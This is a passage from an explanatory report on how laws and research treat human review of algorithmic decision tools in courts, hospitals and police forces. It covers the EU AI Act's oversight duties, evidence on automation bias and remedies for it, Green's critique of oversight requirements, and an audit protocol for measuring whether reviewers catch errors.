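If sentencing law used this test, COMPAS would probably fail it, because judges cannot review its secret formula. Kentucky's old points checklist could pass, even though the recommendation attached to it changed many bail decisions. A transparent score is easier to challenge, but judges may be just as likely to follow it.

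### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, covers technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", so it applies regardless of how much an official relies on the software. The department must rate the system's likely impact on a four-level scale, and its duties increase with the level. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision.

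Canada's directive governs administrative decisions, so it does not cover a sentencing judge. If the same score helped a federal official make an administrative decision about a prisoner, the directive would still apply even if the official signed off on the decision. The word "assists" also covers software that has very little effect. Canada deals with this by setting fewer requirements for low-impact systems, whereas the EU AI Act exempts certain limited tasks.

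### A judge who only signs

The table applies each law's test to a judge who signs whatever the reoffending score suggests without studying the file. The example is hypothetical because most of these laws do not apply to sentencing judges.

| Test | Does it cover the score? | Could the signature defeat the test? |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection, as interpreted in SCHUFA | Yes, if the judge draws strongly on it | Not if the facts come out |
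| UK: no meaningful human involvement | Yes | Not in law, but proof is difficult |
| Loomis: not determinative | The judge has used it unlawfully | Yes, in practice, by citing other reasons |
| US agencies: a principal basis | Yes | No |
| California: substantially replaces | Yes | Not in law, but a record of review could hide the problem |
| Colorado's 2024 text: capable of altering the outcome | Yes | No |
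| FDA: the user can review the basis | Only if the basis is hidden | No, because the user's behaviour is irrelevant |
| Canada: assists or replaces | Yes | No |

On paper, an organisation can escape almost none of these tests by adding a nominal reviewer. But the organisation holds the evidence of what the reviewer did. A defendant sees a signature and perhaps a paragraph of reasons, while the court service knows how long the judge had the file open and how often the judge agrees with the score. Where genuine review removes legal duties, organisations have a reason to describe every review as genuine. Wilson and colleagues argue that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, encouraged companies to claim a "human in the loop" without saying what the human did, because it excluded systems in which a human played a role.

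There is still a good case for tests that depend on reliance. They impose duties where software has real power, even when that is somewhere unexpected, as when the CJEU focused on the credit agency rather than the bank. They also give organisations a reason to review decisions properly. A judge who reads the file, hears the parties and gives a score little weight has not handed the decision to a machine, and courts would have less reason to spend time on careful review if the law treated it the same as deferring to the score. Someone challenging a past decision also needs such a test, because the tool's general purpose does not show what happened in their case.

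Broad tests such as Canada's work better for duties that must begin before anyone uses the tool, because a department cannot know in advance how much its officials will rely on a score, and their reliance may change after a year. Although a Canadian department cannot escape the directive by appointing a nominal reviewer, it might appoint one to appear to comply when the directive requires a human to make the final decision.

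## What makes human review effective

Human approval does little good if the reviewer cannot recognise the tool's mistakes. The EU AI Act therefore sets conditions for human oversight of high-risk tools, but it lets providers and deployers decide most of how to meet them. Researchers have tested several methods of oversight, some with professionals and others only with students or people recruited online.

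### Who must do what under the AI Act

Providers have to design a high-risk tool so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the Act's oversight rule, lists what the tool must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

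- understand the tool's capacities and limits, and notice malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the tool in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

A provider would break this rule if it designed a risk score to trigger a detention order that the judge could not reverse.

The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the duties of deployers, such as court services, hospitals and police forces. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the tool, suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces a further duty for public bodies. Before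 they first use most Annex III tools, they must assess the impact on fundamental rights, describe how they will carry out human oversight, and notify the market surveillance authority. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 puts a separate duty on the individual judge, doctor or officer.

Officials who are formally allowed to override a tool may be unable to do so in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. *TechDispatch #2/2025* describes the case and is published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. A police force that ran a high-risk tool this way would struggle to show that its officers had the authority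 and support that Article 26 requires.

The duty on automation bias is weaker. Providers must enable people to "remain aware" of the bias, but Article 14 does not specify how to show that this awareness changes what people do. A draft European standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes a section on testing for automation bias. The German standards body DIN published the draft in August 2026, with a comment period until 7 October. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such standards will help providers demonstrate compliance. The Commission also plans guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers.

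### Answering before seeing the output

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested interfaces that make it harder to accept an AI's suggestion immediately. They recruited 199 people online to look at pictures of meals and replace an ingredient to reduce the carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. One interface showed the AI's suggestion only on request, another showed it after the participant had chosen, and a third made the participant wait for it.

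These interfaces reduced over-reliance compared with ones that only displayed a suggestion and an explanation, and people who enjoy mentally demanding tasks benefited more than others. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A hospital that chose software by asking its staff which version they preferred could therefore end up with the one that offers the least protection against over-reliance.

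In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with an AI tool. Some had to record their own findings before seeing the tool's. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They did not take longer to complete the task.

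In that experiment, answering first reduced the tool's influence without making the radiologists better at telling good advice from bad. Whether that helps depends on the tool's accuracy. Suppose reviewers normally accept 95% of correct outputs and 70% of wrong ones, and answering first lowers these figures to 90% and 50%. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases with a tool that is 90% accurate, wrong decisions would rise from 115 to 140, because the reviewers would reject more correct outputs. With a tool that is 60% accurate, wrong decisions would fall from 310 to 260.

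Having reviewers record their own answer before they see the tool's output is still useful, because the organisation can measure which decisions changed afterwards. This does not work when the tool ranks files, because reviewers cannot record a view on a file they never open.

### Training and displayed uncertainty

Training people about automation bias seems to reduce some errors more than others. In Skitka's follow-up flight experiment with 144 students, it reduced commission errors (following a wrong instruction) but not omission errors (missing a problem the tool did not flag). Training may teach people to doubt the tool's instructions, but that does not help when the tool gives no instruction.

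Letting reviewers experience a decision aid's failures may work better than describing those failures to them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, ran a simulated process-control task with 24 participants. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, although the training did not eliminate complacency.

The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. Physicians with 20 hours of training in language models still did worse when researchers inserted errors into the models' advice. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites earlier research in which automation bias persisted after training. People still need training to understand what an output means. The EDPS paper describes judges and police officers in the Basque Country who reportedly lacked the training to interpret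 a risk score for partner violence. But organisations should not treat a completed course as evidence that staff will catch errors.

Another remedy is to show a confidence score with each prediction, so that people know when to look more carefully. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this with lay participants, who predicted people's incomes with help from a model. Their paper, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, reports that confidence scores helped participants judge when to trust the model but did not make their final predictions more accurate. To improve on a low-confidence prediction, a reviewer still needs knowledge that the tool lacks.

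Physicians are more likely to have that knowledge, which may be why displaying accuracy cues beside a chatbot's advice raised their scores. However, confidence scores will not help much if the tool gives wrong answers high confidence scores. Explanations gave clinicians no clear protection against bad advice.

### A second reader

Article 14 bars deployers of remote biometric identification systems from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so it could be missing in cases where a wrong match leads to an arrest.

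Article 26 gives suspects some further protection. Police who use such a system on recorded images may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on its output. They also need authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, to search for a particular suspect, but not to initially identify a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence.

Good evidence supports combining separate judgements. *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips et al., 2018) tested professional face examiners on difficult pairs of photographs. Averaging several examiners' ratings was substantially more accurate than relying on one examiner's. Combining one examiner's rating with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings. The researchers combined the ratings statistically, so the examiners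 did not see the algorithm's verdict before giving their own.

Two people who know the software's conclusion are not independent in this way, even if they never speak to each other. The face-matching volunteers accepted weaker resemblance after seeing a "same person" label, and two officers could both do the same. A police force could reduce this risk by giving each officer several similar faces without revealing which one the software had picked. The draft European standard has a section on keeping reviewers of biometric matches independent, so the final version could make such arrangements more common.

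Adding a second reader also takes time. In Sweden's mammography trial, screening went well even though AI removed most second readings, so hospitals should not assume that a second reader is always worth the time.

### Planted errors and caseloads

An organisation can measure vigilance by slipping cases with known answers into ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) did this with radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workflow of a hospital's screening service. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later read the same mammograms in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

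The experiment did not involve AI, but it shows why a test full of errors can make reviewers seem more vigilant than they usually are. A hospital could use the same method to measure how often its radiologists accept a tool's wrong category, as long as it planted errors rarely and none could affect a patient's treatment. A police force would need even stricter safeguards, because a planted face match must never lead officers to a real person's home.

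The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, recommends planting anomalies as long as they do not harm individuals or impair the reviewers' performance. It also recommends capping reviewers' workload for each shift and giving them no other tasks during oversight. The checklist contains no trials of these measures.

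The case for limiting workloads rests mostly on indirect evidence. Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, analysed about 2.9 million radiology examinations and found that serious errors were more common on longer and busier shifts. This correlation does not show what would happen if a hospital capped the number of AI outputs each radiologist reviewed.

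For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with four groups of three people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as focusing on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses.

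Checking only selected cases would make better use of a court's or hospital's limited time, but it misses errors that nobody expects. If reviewers open only the cases in which the tool reports low confidence, they will never discover errors it makes with high confidence about a particular group of patients. Checking a small random sample of the remaining cases would give them a chance to find these errors.

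### Which overrides were right

The best evidence that professionals can catch a decision-support tool's errors during their daily work comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined a period when a technical fault caused the county's software to display some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

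The researchers could detect this because they could work out what the scores should have been. Even the correct score does not prove which decision was right, since a call worker may know something about the family that the score does not reflect.

The EDPS checklist recommends recording every override and auditing a sample of decision logs, such as 10%, that includes both positive and negative outcomes. It also suggests override frequency as a performance indicator, but making it a target would be risky because staff could meet it by rejecting correct outputs. Auditors should instead determine which overrides were right and also check a sample of accepted outputs. Such an audit measures how well review works, but whether it also improves review is largely untested.

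### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green, who ran the bail experiments with Chen, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he argues that these policies assume people can oversee the algorithms effectively. If people can't, the requirement makes the tool look safe without fixing its faults, and an agency can then justify adopting software it should have rejected. When the software causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the frontline official who approved the output. One of Green's examples is the Loomis ruling, which relied on judges to use the score with discretion.

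Australia's Robodebt scandal shows why blaming reviewers can be unfair and can leave the cause of poor review in place. From 2016 to 2019, the government used automated income matching to demand money from people on welfare. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but according to the EDPS paper, many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

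Green proposes making institutions responsible for oversight instead of relying mainly on individuals. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Under the AI Act's impact assessment for public bodies, a police force must describe its oversight measures and notify an authority, but it does not have to prove that the measures work or win public approval.

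Institutional oversight cannot entirely replace individual review, because a council that approves a risk score will not know each defendant's circumstances. Putting every hospital tool through a public approval process could also delay useful ones. But institutions can reject a poor tool or hire more reviewers, which an officer on a night shift cannot do.

The other reply to Green is that the AI Act also imposes duties that do not depend on the reviewer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists them: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Human oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met these requirements. But Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*,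 point out that a provider who builds on another company's model may lack the technical information to demonstrate compliance. The same problem could arise with software that drafts judgments.

These duties make the AI Act less vulnerable to Green's objection than a law whose only safeguard is a human reviewer. The problem remains, though, because providers of most court and police tools assess their own compliance, and a provider can show that its tool is accurate without showing that officers will notice its remaining errors.

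The EDPS takes a similar view to Green, warning in its 2025 paper that human oversight cannot compensate for faulty tools. In its checklist, it also advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. Review can also come too late. If software wrongly identifies someone for arrest and search, that person has already suffered harm by the time an officer releases them.

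The 2025 paper also sets out four conditions for effective oversight, taken from research by Sterz and colleagues (2024). Reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to judge the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. A provider can supply the first two through good design, but the other two depend heavily on the employer. Where staff rely very much on recommendations, the EDPS wants deployers to treat the system as if it made the decisions automatically, and to organise oversight accordingly.

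### A protocol for measuring review

A court, hospital or police force can test its own reviewers with the following steps, several of which draw on the EDPS checklist:

1. Before the tool goes live, decide how to establish the right answer without it. A hospital can use biopsies and later scans, and a police force can check a face match against fingerprints or travel records. A court may need a panel of judges who read the file without the score, although even a unanimous panel can be wrong.
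2. Select cases at random, including ones in which reviewers accept the output. Record the output, the final decision and the time spent on review.
3. Withhold the output in another random group of cases, if law and safety allow. If withholding a danger score could put a victim at risk, have a second officer assess the same file without the score and act on the higher of the two levels.
4. Have assessors who have not seen the output or the final decision establish the right answer in both groups.
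5. Count the wrong outputs that reviewers corrected and subtract the correct outputs that they overturned. Repeat the count for different groups of defendants, patients or victims, and for busy and quiet shifts.
6. Plant a few known errors in cases that cannot affect anyone, and record how many the reviewers catch.
7. Decide in advance which results would lead to changes in the review or withdrawal of the tool. Repeat the test after every major software update.

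Suppose a hospital audits 1,000 random cases and finds that the tool was wrong in 60. The doctors corrected 24 of those errors but overturned 10 correct outputs, leaving 46 errors. Review therefore reduced the total by 14, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 25. An auditor who looked only at the 34 overrides would find that 24 were right but would miss the 36 errors the doctors had accepted. A much smaller audit would be of little use, since 100 cases would contain only about six of the tool's errors.

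The hospital also needs to compare these results with those of doctors who did not see the tool's output. If those doctors made 80 errors in another 1,000 random cases, the tool and the review together are an improvement. If they made only 20, the hospital would probably have fewer errors without the tool, even though its reviewing doctors correct more errors than they introduce.
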